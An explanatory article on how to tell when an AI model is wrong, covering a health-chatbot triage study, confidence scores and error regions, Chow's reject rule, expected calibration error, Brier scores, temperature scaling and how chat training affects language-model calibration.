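# Knowing when an AI model is wrong: calibrated confidence, error detection and trust

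## What does it mean to know when a model is wrong?

An AI model's wrong answers usually have the same form and tone as its right ones. Researchers who work on calibrated confidence and error detection look for ways to tell the two apart before anyone acts on them. They study both classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories (such as chest images with or without fluid around the lung), and language models, which produce text. Most of their methods come from statistics and machine learning. In related work, researchers who study how people use machines examine what users do with a tool that is right most of the time.

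### One answer and the average behind it

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot feature that, among other things, advises people how urgently to see a doctor. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race and sex (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). One case was a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for twelve hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The result of a breathing test was well below the patient's usual level, and carbon dioxide in the blood had begun to rise. Three physicians had used clinical guidelines to place the case in the most urgent of four categories, which meant going to the emergency department immediately. ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of the 16 variants.

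The explanations read well, and nothing in their wording would alert a reader who did not already know the medicine. One described the carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, and others included the reassurance that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences".

Average accuracy is little help in knowing when a model is wrong. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement, the tool was right on 66.2% of the cases with a single correct category, but on 93.0% of semi-urgent cases and 48.4% of emergencies. By specialty, it got all 32 endocrine answers right and only one of 32 gastrointestinal ones, though each of those results comes from a single scenario. A person with worsening asthma who knew the average would still not know whether to go to hospital.

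Newer models do better, but the difficulty remains. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 gave an acceptable recommendation on respiratory questions 88.7% of the time, and in 42 of 50 high-risk responses. The cases were different, so comparing the two sets of figures does not directly measure progress. But anyone who receives one of the other eight high-risk responses is in much the same position as the asthma patient.

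There is also a dispute over whether the asthma answer was wrong. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that the emergency figure rests on four written cases, and that asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The physician who audited their own study disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. They also ran the same four cases through six other models. With the original answer format, which demanded a single letter, 17% of responses were not urgent enough. When the cases were written in a patient's words and the models answered in prose, the figure was 50%, but every response counted as an error advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the scoring put in the 24-to-48-hour category. An answer is always judged wrong by some standard, and any faults in that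 standard carry over to measures of the model's confidence.

### Signals on single answers, and knowledge of error regions

Suppose the physicians' label is right. There are two quite different ways in which the patient could have had a warning.

One way to know when a model is wrong is from a signal attached to its answer. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the goal as systems that "know what they don't know", and gives the example of a chatbot that displays a confidence score beside each answer. The signal can also come from outside the model, as an error flag. Oumi, an AI company, built a checker that compares each claim in a text with the sources the text cites and labels it supported or unsupported. Unlike an average error rate, these labels show which particular claims are in doubt. When Oumi applied the checker to the AI summaries at the top of Google's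 search results in early 2026, about 91% of the summaries contained the correct answer to a factual question, but the cited sources supported only 67% of the individual claims. Google objected that the test questions did not resemble real searches.

The other kind of warning is knowledge of an error region, a describable set of inputs on which the model fails unusually often. A user can have this knowledge before asking anything. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no under-triage in 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, but 33 cases in 64 responses about asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. They infer that the tool recognises textbook emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is developing. Two scenarios are weak evidence for such a broad region. "Worsening asthma" is a safer description, and it would be enough for this patient,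 who could skip the chatbot and call a doctor.

The two kinds of knowledge have different weaknesses. A confidence score comes with every answer, but it may be high even when the answer is wrong. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also caution that scores like those in the triage test, which required a confidence from 0 to 100% with each answer, change with the prompt. Knowing a region where the model makes errors is useful however confident an answer sounds. But somebody has to find the region first, knowing it doesn't help with errors elsewhere, and a model update can make that knowledge out of date.

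Both can also break down under distribution shift, when the cases a model handles in use differ from those its developers trained or tested it on. Nathan Ng, a machine-learning researcher interviewed in Zewe's *When to trust an AI model*, describes the usual mistake, which is to see a model do very well where it is strong and assume that it will do as well in other settings.

### Ten answers

We can define the remaining terms with an invented example, in which a health chatbot answers ten questions and gets seven right. The table shows three sets of confidence scores it might give those ten answers.

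| Answers | Outcome | Subject | Calibrated scores | Overconfident scores | Flat scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Right | Various | 80% | 95% | 70% |
| 5 | Wrong | Asthma | 80% | 95% | 70% |
| 6 to 8 | Right | Various | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| 9 | Wrong | Asthma | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| 10 | Wrong | Dose of an unnamed medicine | 60% | 90% | 70% |

**Confidence** is a number or phrase attached to an answer to indicate how likely the answer is to be correct. Both "95%" and "almost certainly" are examples, though the phrase is harder to check.

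**Calibration** is agreement between confidence and accuracy. In the first set of scores, five answers carry 80% and four of them are right; five carry 60% and three are right. The numbers mean what they appear to mean. Zewe's example is a model that is 49% confident that a medical image shows fluid around the lung: across all the images with that score, it should be right 49% of the time. Calibration is therefore a property of groups of answers, and no single answer can show it or refute it. (Real tests need far more than ten, and formulas for the size of the mismatch.)

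A model is **overconfident** when its confidence is higher than its accuracy on the answers given at that confidence level. In the second set, the chatbot gives 95% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time, and 90% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time.

**Ranking** is how well confidence places right answers above wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the scores are. The overconfident scores rank the ten answers exactly as the calibrated scores do, since both put the same five on top. The flat scores are perfectly calibrated, because all ten answers are scored at 70% and seven are right, but they don't show which three are wrong. A chatbot that printed its average accuracy under every answer would produce flat scores like these.

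**Selective prediction** means giving an answer only when confidence in it passes a threshold. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the "reject option", which Chow analysed in 1970 as a trade-off between making errors and rejecting cases. With the calibrated scores and a threshold of 70%, the chatbot gives answers 1 to 5 and withholds the rest.

**Coverage** is the share of cases that the model answers, here five of ten, or 50%. **Selective risk** is the error rate among the cases it answers, here one in five, or 20%, down from 30% when it answered everything. However, three of the five withheld answers were right. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) notes that neither accuracy on the answered questions nor coverage is sufficient by itself. A chatbot that gave only answer 1 would have a selective risk of zero but would be nearly useless. For this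 reason, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at the same coverage. Plotting selective risk against coverage at a series of thresholds gives a risk-coverage curve.

Knowing a region where the chatbot fails can catch errors that the threshold misses. Answer 5 is wrong but passes the threshold at 80% confidence. A user who knew that the chatbot fails on asthma would set aside answers 5 and 9 and keep the other eight, seven of which are right. The result is an error rate of 12.5% at 80% coverage, which is both a lower error rate and higher coverage than the threshold gives. The example is designed to give this result. If errors were spread evenly across subjects, there would be no such region, and the user would have only the confidence scores.

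**Abstention** is declining to answer, for example by writing "I don't know" or passing the case to a person. Besides low confidence, the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) considers two other reasons to abstain: the question may have no answer, or answering may conflict with human values. Question 10 asks for the dose of a medicine without naming it, so medical knowledge is not enough to answer it. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) shows why a single confidence threshold works poorly for both wrong answers and unanswerable questions. Their confidence scores overlap, so a threshold strict enough to exclude the unanswerable questions also withholds many correct answers.

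### Where uncertainty comes from

Of the three wrong answers, number 10 was wrong because of the question, while numbers 5 and 9 were wrong because of something the model had not learned about asthma. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the terms to the Latin *alea*, for dice, and the Greek *episteme*, for knowledge.

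Noise is the uncertainty that remains after a model has learned everything there is to learn. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the standard example of a fair coin: no further training will produce a better forecast than 50% heads. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that noise in language usually comes from ambiguity, as when a phrase has several meanings or a question has several good answers. Its example of a gap in knowledge is a model trained mainly on English that has to process a language with little written text. Training on more text in other languages narrows that gap. The textbook rule is therefore that more data reduces gaps but not noise.

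The line between noise and ignorance can move. Somebody who knew exactly how a coin left the hand could predict the toss better than chance, so what looked like noise would really be ignorance. *Position* (2025) describes a similar disagreement about models that are too simple for their task. A straight line won't fit a curve, even with unlimited data. Some researchers count the leftover error as irreducible, while others reply that a better model would remove it.

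In practice, this means a chatbot should be able to ask follow-up questions. It can learn which medicine the user meant in question 10 by asking, but not through further training. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 37% of the models' prose answers included at least one direct question to the patient, and that 60% made the urgent advice depend on something the model had not been told, such as a glucose reading. The original triage test ruled this out by instructing ChatGPT Health to choose a category even if it would normally ask for clarification.

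A harder objection is that some gaps never close with more data of the same sort. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a construction that has two groups of cases. All the training data come from the first group, where the correct label is a coin flip. In the second group, a hidden fact makes every label yes or every label no. The model's uncertainty about the second group is pure ignorance, yet a million more examples from the first group would leave it at fifty-fifty, because they carry no information about the hidden fact. A single example from the second group would reveal it. Young therefore separates gaps that more of the same data can fill from gaps that only data from elsewhere can fill. If the chatbot's trouble with asthma is a gap that needs data from elsewhere, another hundred thousand sore throat cases will not fix it.

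### Appropriate reliance

Knowing when a model is wrong matters only if it changes what people do with its answers. Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's output when it is right, and rejecting or checking it when it is wrong. The founding text on this is *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of automation in general. It distinguishes misuse, which is relying on a machine when one should not, from disuse, which is rejecting help the machine could have given. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) applies the distinction to self-driving cars. Drivers misuse the system when they trust it too much and endanger others, and disuse it when they trust it too little and keep hold of the wheel when the car would have driven more safely.

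Moderate trust can lead to worse decisions than accepting everything if it matches a model's average reliability but doesn't vary with how reliable each answer is. Of the chatbot's ten answers, seven are right and three are wrong, so a user who accepts them all takes in three errors and one who rejects them all loses seven good answers. Suppose another user knows that the chatbot is right 70% of the time and accepts 70% of its answers, picked at random. On average, this user accepts 4.9 of the right answers and rejects 0.9 of the wrong ones, which makes 5.8 good decisions out of ten. A user who accepted everything would have made seven.

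A user who accepts the answers given at 80% confidence and checks those given at 60% makes five checks and misses one error. If the user also checks any answer about asthma, one more check catches that error. The user's trust is well placed because it is higher for more reliable answers. Its overall level depends on the tool.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm an error would do. People sometimes skip checks even when they are easy. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes a family lawsuit over an Oregon winery in which one side's briefs contained 15 citations to nonexistent court cases and eight invented quotations. All were hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a language model states as fact. The court found that the lawyers had not tried to verify the citations in a citator, the standard index for looking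 up cases.

Users also need a model's failures to follow a pattern they can learn. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT Health would show a crisis-line banner to a patient who reported suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, and in none of 16 when the same message also included normal laboratory results. Where reliability varies like this, they argue, users cannot learn when to rely on a system and when to override it. A clinician could learn to distrust the tool on asthma, but hardly anyone would guess that including normal laboratory results stops the banner from appearing.

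## Why can knowing where a model fails matter more than knowing where it is right?

Suppose someone follows a health chatbot's advice unless they have a reason not to. Learning that the chatbot is reliable on sore throats won't change what they do, because they would have followed that advice anyway. But if they learn that it often underestimates how serious asthma is, they will call a doctor the next time they wheeze.

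Knowing where a model is right matters more to someone who already checks everything it says. A person who always calls a doctor before acting on a chatbot's advice has no use for a warning that it is unreliable about asthma, but an assurance that it is reliable about sore throats could save them a phone call.

### What a piece of information is worth

Decision theorists value information by how much it improves a decision. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a signal as the best average payoff someone can get with it minus the best they can get without it. In the paper's example, someone decides whether to carry an umbrella. They lose 50 points for carrying one on a dry day, 100 for being caught in the rain without one, and none otherwise.

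Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, and you lose 100 points if it rains and you have no umbrella, or 50 if you carry one on a dry day. Without a forecast, leaving the umbrella at home is better, because you lose 30 points on average, compared with 35 if you take it. A perfect forecast would save you those 30 points. But taking the umbrella is better only when the chance of rain is above one in three. A forecast that always puts the chance between 25% and 33% therefore saves you nothing, however accurate it is, because you would leave the umbrella at home every time.

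Seeing the result of a free test before acting never lowers the expected payoff, and raises it only if some possible result would change the choice. Someone who must act without the result has to pick one act to cover every possibility, while someone who sees it first can pick the best act for each result, even if that is the same act every time. I. J. Good published a general proof of this in 1967, which Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out and traces back to an unpublished sketch by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s.

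The proof assumes that the test takes no money, time or effort and doesn't change the situation. Skyrms's counterexample is a film in which Costello makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The proof also assumes that the person draws the right conclusion and acts on it. Users of AI tools often don't meet these conditions, because a list of error regions takes time to read and a user who forgets it when making a decision gains nothing from it. The calculations below therefore give an upper bound on the benefit of knowing where a model fails.

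Knowing how likely a model is to be wrong can change a decision even when the model's classification stays the same. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes a model that estimates the chance of disease from an eye scan. It would classify both a scan with a 0.1% chance and one with a 30% chance as healthy, but a doctor would probably order more tests for the second patient.

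### A less accurate model can leave fewer errors

Suppose a clinic can choose between two models to handle the same 1,000 cases. Model A is 95% accurate, and its 50 errors follow no pattern that anyone can see. Model B is 90% accurate, but 90 of its 100 errors fall among 150 cases that staff can recognise immediately, such as all the patients with asthma. A nurse has time to check 150 cases and corrects every error she finds.

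With model A she has to choose cases at random. Her 150 checks cover 15% of the cases, so on average they catch seven or eight errors and leave about 42. With model B she checks the asthma cases, corrects 90 errors and leaves 10. To leave only 10 errors with model A, she would have to check 800 cases at random.

The result depends on how many answers she checks and how many errors she catches. If she checks none, model A is better, with 50 errors against 100. Model B becomes better once she has time to check about 91 answers. If she checks all 150 but misses some of the errors among them, model B is still better as long as she catches more than about 61% of those errors. The result also depends on her having no way to tell which of model A's answers are more likely to be wrong. If A attached a confidence score to each answer, and its 150 least confident answers contained more than 40 of its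 errors, A would be the better choice again.

So the choice also depends on what the nurse already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that an assistant should be judged by how much it adds to what the person already knows, and that a more accurate model may add nothing if it improves only on cases the person already gets right. Model B suits a clinic whose nurse is good at asthma. If she also finds asthma cases hard, she will correct few of the model's errors, and the clinic should probably buy model A.

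In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argue that people who know a model's error boundary, meaning when it errs, can decide when to accept its recommendations and when to override them. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to training in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* They trained classifiers to maximise the payoff of the user and model together, even if the model's own accuracy suffered. They assumed that the user accepts confident recommendations and solves the remaining cases alone, which takes effort but always gives the right answer.

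On an artificial dataset designed to illustrate the idea, a simple linear model lost 16.5 percentage points of accuracy while the team's measured payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On all four real datasets, which covered two kinds of credit decision, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the measured payoff fell for both types of model the researchers tried. The expected payoff, which they calculated from the models' own confidence, rose in six of those eight comparisons. A less accurate model can clearly be the better tool, but this experiment gives little reason to think that developers can produce one on demand.

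### When to withhold an answer

The same reasoning gives a rule for when a model should abstain. Score a right answer as +1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −L, so that L is the cost of an error measured against the benefit of a right answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worth on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

If abstaining scores zero, answering is better on average when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one. If an error loses three times what a right answer gains, L is 3 and the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. The threshold is 90% when L is 9 and 99% when L is 99. If L is zero, as on a test with no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always guess.

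This is a form of Chow's rule. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, derived it in 1957 for machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques, and returned to it in 1970. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers. Chow assigned separate losses to errors, rejections and correct readings. He proved that a machine minimises its expected loss by rejecting a character whenever the probability of its most likely reading falls below a fixed threshold. With the scores above, that threshold is L/(1 + L). Chow also allowed some errors to count more than others, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine.

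Every rejection rule also withholds some answers that would have been right. Chow's 1970 paper showed that the threshold determines how many right answers are lost for each additional error prevented. At a threshold of 75%, borderline answers are right three times in four, so withholding four more of them prevents one error and loses three right answers. At 95%, preventing one more error loses 19 right answers. The threshold also limits the selective risk. If the probabilities are correct, at most a quarter of the answers that pass a 75% threshold can be wrong, and usually far fewer are.

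A model does not need a precise probability to follow the rule, because extra precision is useful only if it moves a case across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an 80% threshold, where it makes no difference whether the probability is known to be above 88% or above 96%, since the model answers in either case.

The estimated probabilities do have to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when those estimates contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class, which did better on remote-sensing images. The overconfident chatbot in the earlier ten-answer example assigned 95% confidence to answers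 that were right 80% of the time. With L at 9, it would give those answers when it should withhold them.

Scoring an abstention as zero is also a simplification, because somebody usually has to deal with the case. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* replaces the zero with the value of the user's own attempt. The user should accept an answer if its confidence is at least a − c/(1 + L), where a is the user's own accuracy and c is the penalty for the effort of working it out. If L is still 3 and c is 0.4, a specialist who is right 95% of the time should accept answers with at least 85% confidence and work out the rest, while a trainee who is right 70% of the time should accept answers with at least 60% confidence.

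### Where the asymmetry comes from

If people could sort every case perfectly into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong, a list of the failures would contain the same information as a list of the successes, because they could work out either list from the other. One list can be more useful than the other only because of how people treat the model's answers by default, the consequences of mistakes, the rarity of errors, or gaps in what people know.

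Under Chow's rule, whether to rely on a model by default depends on L, the harm from a wrong answer relative to the benefit from a right one. Model B is right 90% of the time, so someone who knows nothing more about it should rely on all its answers if L is below 9 and on none of them if L is above 9. The table shows what the clinic gains by learning that B makes 90 errors in the 150 asthma cases and 10 in the other 850. In this example, the clinic either uses or ignores each answer, without checking any.

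| Cost of an error (L) | Best policy without this knowledge | Score | Best policy with it | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Use all 1,000 answers | 600 | Ignore the 150 on asthma | 810 | 210 |
| 20 | Use none | 0 | Use the other 850 | 640 | 640 |
| 100 | Use none | 0 | Use none | 0 | 0 |

The clinic learns exactly the same thing in each row. When L is 3, it benefits from the warning about asthma. When L is 20, it would not have used the model at all, and benefits from the assurance about everything else. When L is 100, even the 98.8% accuracy outside asthma is too low, so the knowledge changes nothing. (That happens once L passes 84.)

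Many tools stop being worth relying on by default once the harm from an error is a modest multiple of the benefit from a right answer. For example, a user who knew only ChatGPT Health's average of 66.2% in the triage test should stop relying on it once an error does about twice as much harm as a right answer does good, assuming every error is equally bad.

When someone knows whether only a few of a model's answers are right or wrong, and errors are rare, knowing about wrong answers helps more than knowing about the same number of right ones. Model A, for example, makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and a nurse can check 150 of them. If somebody tells her about ten of the wrong answers, she can correct all ten. If they instead tell her about ten of the right answers, she can leave those out when she picks cases at random, which raises the number of errors she expects to catch from 7.50 to 7.58.

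Because knowledge of a model has gaps, some cases will be on neither a list of its known failures nor a list of its validated uses, meaning the kinds of case on which testers have found it reliable enough. In these cases, people working from the list of failures will accept the model's answer by default, while people working from the list of validated uses will check the answer or ignore it.

### Failures that nobody has listed

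A list of known failures gives no information about the failures nobody has found. Rudner and Toner think this is the usual situation under distribution shift. Engineers who train a self-driving car in San Francisco and plan to launch it in Boston can prepare for snow, because they know it is coming, but they cannot list everything else the car might encounter on the street.

Confidence scores do not reliably show where a model fails. Rudner and Toner give the example of a model that reads handwritten zip codes and has to divide its probability among the ten digits. It cannot answer "none of the above", so it will read a squashed bug on the page as a digit. If that digit gets a high score, Chow's rule would accept it.

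*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of rejection for models that can decline to make a prediction. Ambiguity rejection applies to cases in regions where the model has not captured the true pattern, and novelty rejection applies to cases too unlike the training data. A list of known failures resembles ambiguity rejection, and a list of validated uses resembles novelty rejection. A novelty filter can stop a case before it reaches the model, without anyone having to predict how the model would go wrong. But a filter that doesn't use the model's output cannot catch its errors on familiar cases.

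The cautious approach requires more checking. Suppose model B's next 1,000 cases include the 150 on asthma, 600 of kinds the clinic has tested (with 6 errors), 200 ordinary cases it has not tested (with 4 errors) and 50 of a kind nobody foresaw (with 40 errors). A nurse who checks only the known failures makes 150 checks and misses 50 errors. If she accepts only the tested kinds and checks the rest, she makes 400 checks and misses 6. The extra 250 checks prevent 44 errors, or about one for every six checks.

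Without the 50 unforeseen cases, the 200 extra checks would prevent only four errors. A busy clinic might reasonably decide that one error per fifty checks is too little for advice about sore throats, but the same checks would be well worth doing if each of those errors could kill someone. The clinic cannot know beforehand how many unforeseen cases will come, so it has to decide mainly by how bad an unforeseen error could be.

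When a model's failure would be catastrophic, people should by default not rely on it, and they need a list of validated uses. Waymo follows this approach by limiting its driverless cars to approved areas and conditions. A longer list of known failures would not justify sending the cars anywhere else, because the list could still be incomplete.

Showing that a model is reliable for a particular use takes many tests, however. ChatGPT Health made no errors in 128 responses to textbook emergencies. Even if these had been independent cases, a tool that fails 2.3% of the time would have a one-in-twenty chance of passing such a test. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 tests with no failures. The 128 responses were to variants of a handful of written cases, so they support a much weaker conclusion.

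The entries also have to be narrow. Rudner and Toner warn that a medical model trained on images from one hospital may fail at another that uses different equipment. An entry that said only "retinal scans" would cover the second hospital's images, so it should also name the type of camera. Once a hospital has approved a use this specific, its doctors will normally rely on the model for it, and from then on they benefit most from learning which scans it still gets wrong.

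## How closely does a model's confidence match its accuracy?

Chow's rule compares a probability with a threshold, so the quality of its decisions depends on how accurate the probability is. Researchers can estimate that probability for a language model's answer in several ways, and the resulting confidence scores often differ.

### How to get a confidence score

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each category. A function called softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives probabilities that add up to 100%. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The classifier picks the category with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

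Each time a language model adds a token (a word or part of a word) to its text, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it chooses can therefore serve as its confidence. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, obtained this probability for 14 chat models by searching each response for the letter the model chose.

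Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. A low probability for "Washington" may mean only that "George Washington" was also likely. Researchers often average the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, but a model that reasons at length before answering produces many tokens that have little to do with whether the answer is right. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) therefore also tests an average over the final answer alone.

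Another method avoids the problem of wording by asking the model about an answer it has already given. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability the model assigned to "(A)" P(True).

The simplest method is to ask for a percentage, or for a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". It works with any chatbot, including those whose makers do not reveal token probabilities. But the percentage is itself generated text, and it need not match the probabilities that the model computes. (Researchers can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.)

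### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, calculate it by sorting answers into bins according to their confidence. In each bin they take the difference between accuracy and average confidence, ignoring its sign. They then average these gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

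ECE = sum over all bins of (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

where n is the number of answers in the bin and N is the total number. Suppose a health chatbot answers 1,000 questions, and its confidence scores fall into three bins.

| Confidence bin | Answers (n) | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | n / N × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | 200 | 65% | 70% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 80–90% | 300 | 85% | 75% | 10 | 3.0 |
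| 90–100% | 500 | 96% | 88% | 8 | 4.0 |

The ECE is 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 percentage points. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

The chatbot's average confidence is 86.5% and its overall accuracy is 80.5%, a difference of only 6 points. This difference understates the miscalibration, because underconfidence in the lowest bin offsets some of the overconfidence in the others. ECE ignores the sign of each bin's gap, so errors in different bins can't cancel, but errors within a bin still can. Suppose the 80–90% bin contains 100 answers at 81% confidence, of which 89 are right, and 100 answers at 89% confidence, of which 81 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. But every score is off by 8 points, and the answers with higher confidence are more likely to be wrong.

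Narrower bins reduce this cancelling but make the measurement noisier. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, a bin with ten answers at 80% confidence will show a gap of nearly 10 points on average, by chance. With 1,000 answers in the bin, the average gap shrinks to about one point. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Other researchers square the gaps before averaging and then take the square root, which gives more weight to large gaps and produces a result of 8.2 points in the example above. ECE is therefore more useful for comparing models within a study than across studies.

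A model can have a low ECE and still give bad answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model whose answers are all wrong has a calibration error of zero if it gives each one 0% confidence. The uninformative flat scores in the earlier ten-answer example also have an ECE of zero.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 in a weather journal, does separate flat scores from more informative ones. It is the average squared difference between the confidence f and the outcome o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

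Brier score = average of (f − o)²

Lower values are better. In the ten-answer example, the value is 0.200 for the calibrated scores, 0.210 for the flat scores and 0.256 for the overconfident scores. Their ECEs are 0, 0 and 22.5 points, respectively.

The best way to get a low Brier score is to report the true probability. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports f, the expected score is

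p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on f, and (f − p)² is smallest, at zero, when f = p.

Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE lacks it, since a model can get a perfect ECE by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The same property makes the Brier score a natural candidate for a training reward. But the Brier score also depends on how predictable the questions are, through p(1 − p), so a lower score on an easier test does not show that a model is better calibrated.

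### Temperature scaling

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on tasks with two categories. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true. They tested two networks on sorting small photographs into 100 categories. LeNet, a small, older network, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9 percentage points. ResNet-110, a more accurate network with 110 layers, had an ECE of 16.5 points, mostly because it was overconfident.

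Guo and colleagues start their explanation with the loss that these networks are trained to minimise, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct category. Once a large network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. Training beyond that point reduced the network's errors on new images from 29% to 27% but made its probabilities worse. They say they cannot claim to have shown the cause.

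The correction they recommended, temperature scaling, adjusts the probabilities after training:

1. Collect labelled cases that the model did not train on.
2. Divide all the model's logits by a single positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax.
3. Choose the T that gives the lowest average loss on these cases, using the same logarithmic loss as in training.
4. Use that T for every new case.

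With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities change from 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2% to 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. The order of the categories stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change.

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, reduced ResNet-110's expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5 points to 1.3. A more flexible method that fitted thousands of numbers raised the error to 25.5 points because it overfitted the small set of labelled cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective correction after training.

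The method assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones, so distribution shift can undo the correction. It also needs the model's logits and enough answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Instead of using such marks, Zollo and colleagues check whether a second response agrees with the first, which works only to the extent that agreement predicts correctness.

### What chat training does to calibration

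Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. To make it useful as a chatbot, they then train it on examples of good responses, and usually also on people's judgements of which responses are better.

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models of up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and found that the largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration got much worse when they replaced one option with "none of the above". P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, was also poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no examples, with typical values close to 50%, but it improved when examples were added.

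Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested a model trained with human feedback, which looked badly miscalibrated. Dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. The training seems to have stretched that model's probabilities fairly uniformly, but Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that a single temperature could not correct.

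Later experiments helped separate the effects of different training stages. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of the open model Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained further on example responses, and one also trained on preferences, using pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Only the version trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated. The paper's explanation is that learning to predict text, including example responses, uses a proper loss, which rewards true probabilities as the Brier score does, while training on preferences does not use one.

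*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the combined effect of extra chat training and the chat format on six newer open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. On average, the base models were 68% accurate with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6 points. The chat versions, prompted in the usual chat format, were 73% accurate with an ECE of 22 points. Most of the increase in ECE remained when the researchers removed the chat format, so the extra training was the main cause.

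They then proposed each of the four options in turn and asked how likely that option was to be right. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE was 11 points with P(True), 41 with a stated percentage and 45 with a phrase. P(True) gave the lowest error for five of the six chat models. Earlier research had found stated percentages to be better calibrated than token probabilities in chat models. One possible reason for the difference is that three quarters of the proposed answers in this test were wrong, so a model that gave every answer a high percentage would have a high ECE. Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 71 points with stated percentages, close to the 75 it would have got by giving 100% to every option.

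The models were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. Users may therefore get a better confidence estimate from a chatbot by pasting its answer into a new conversation as if they had written it.

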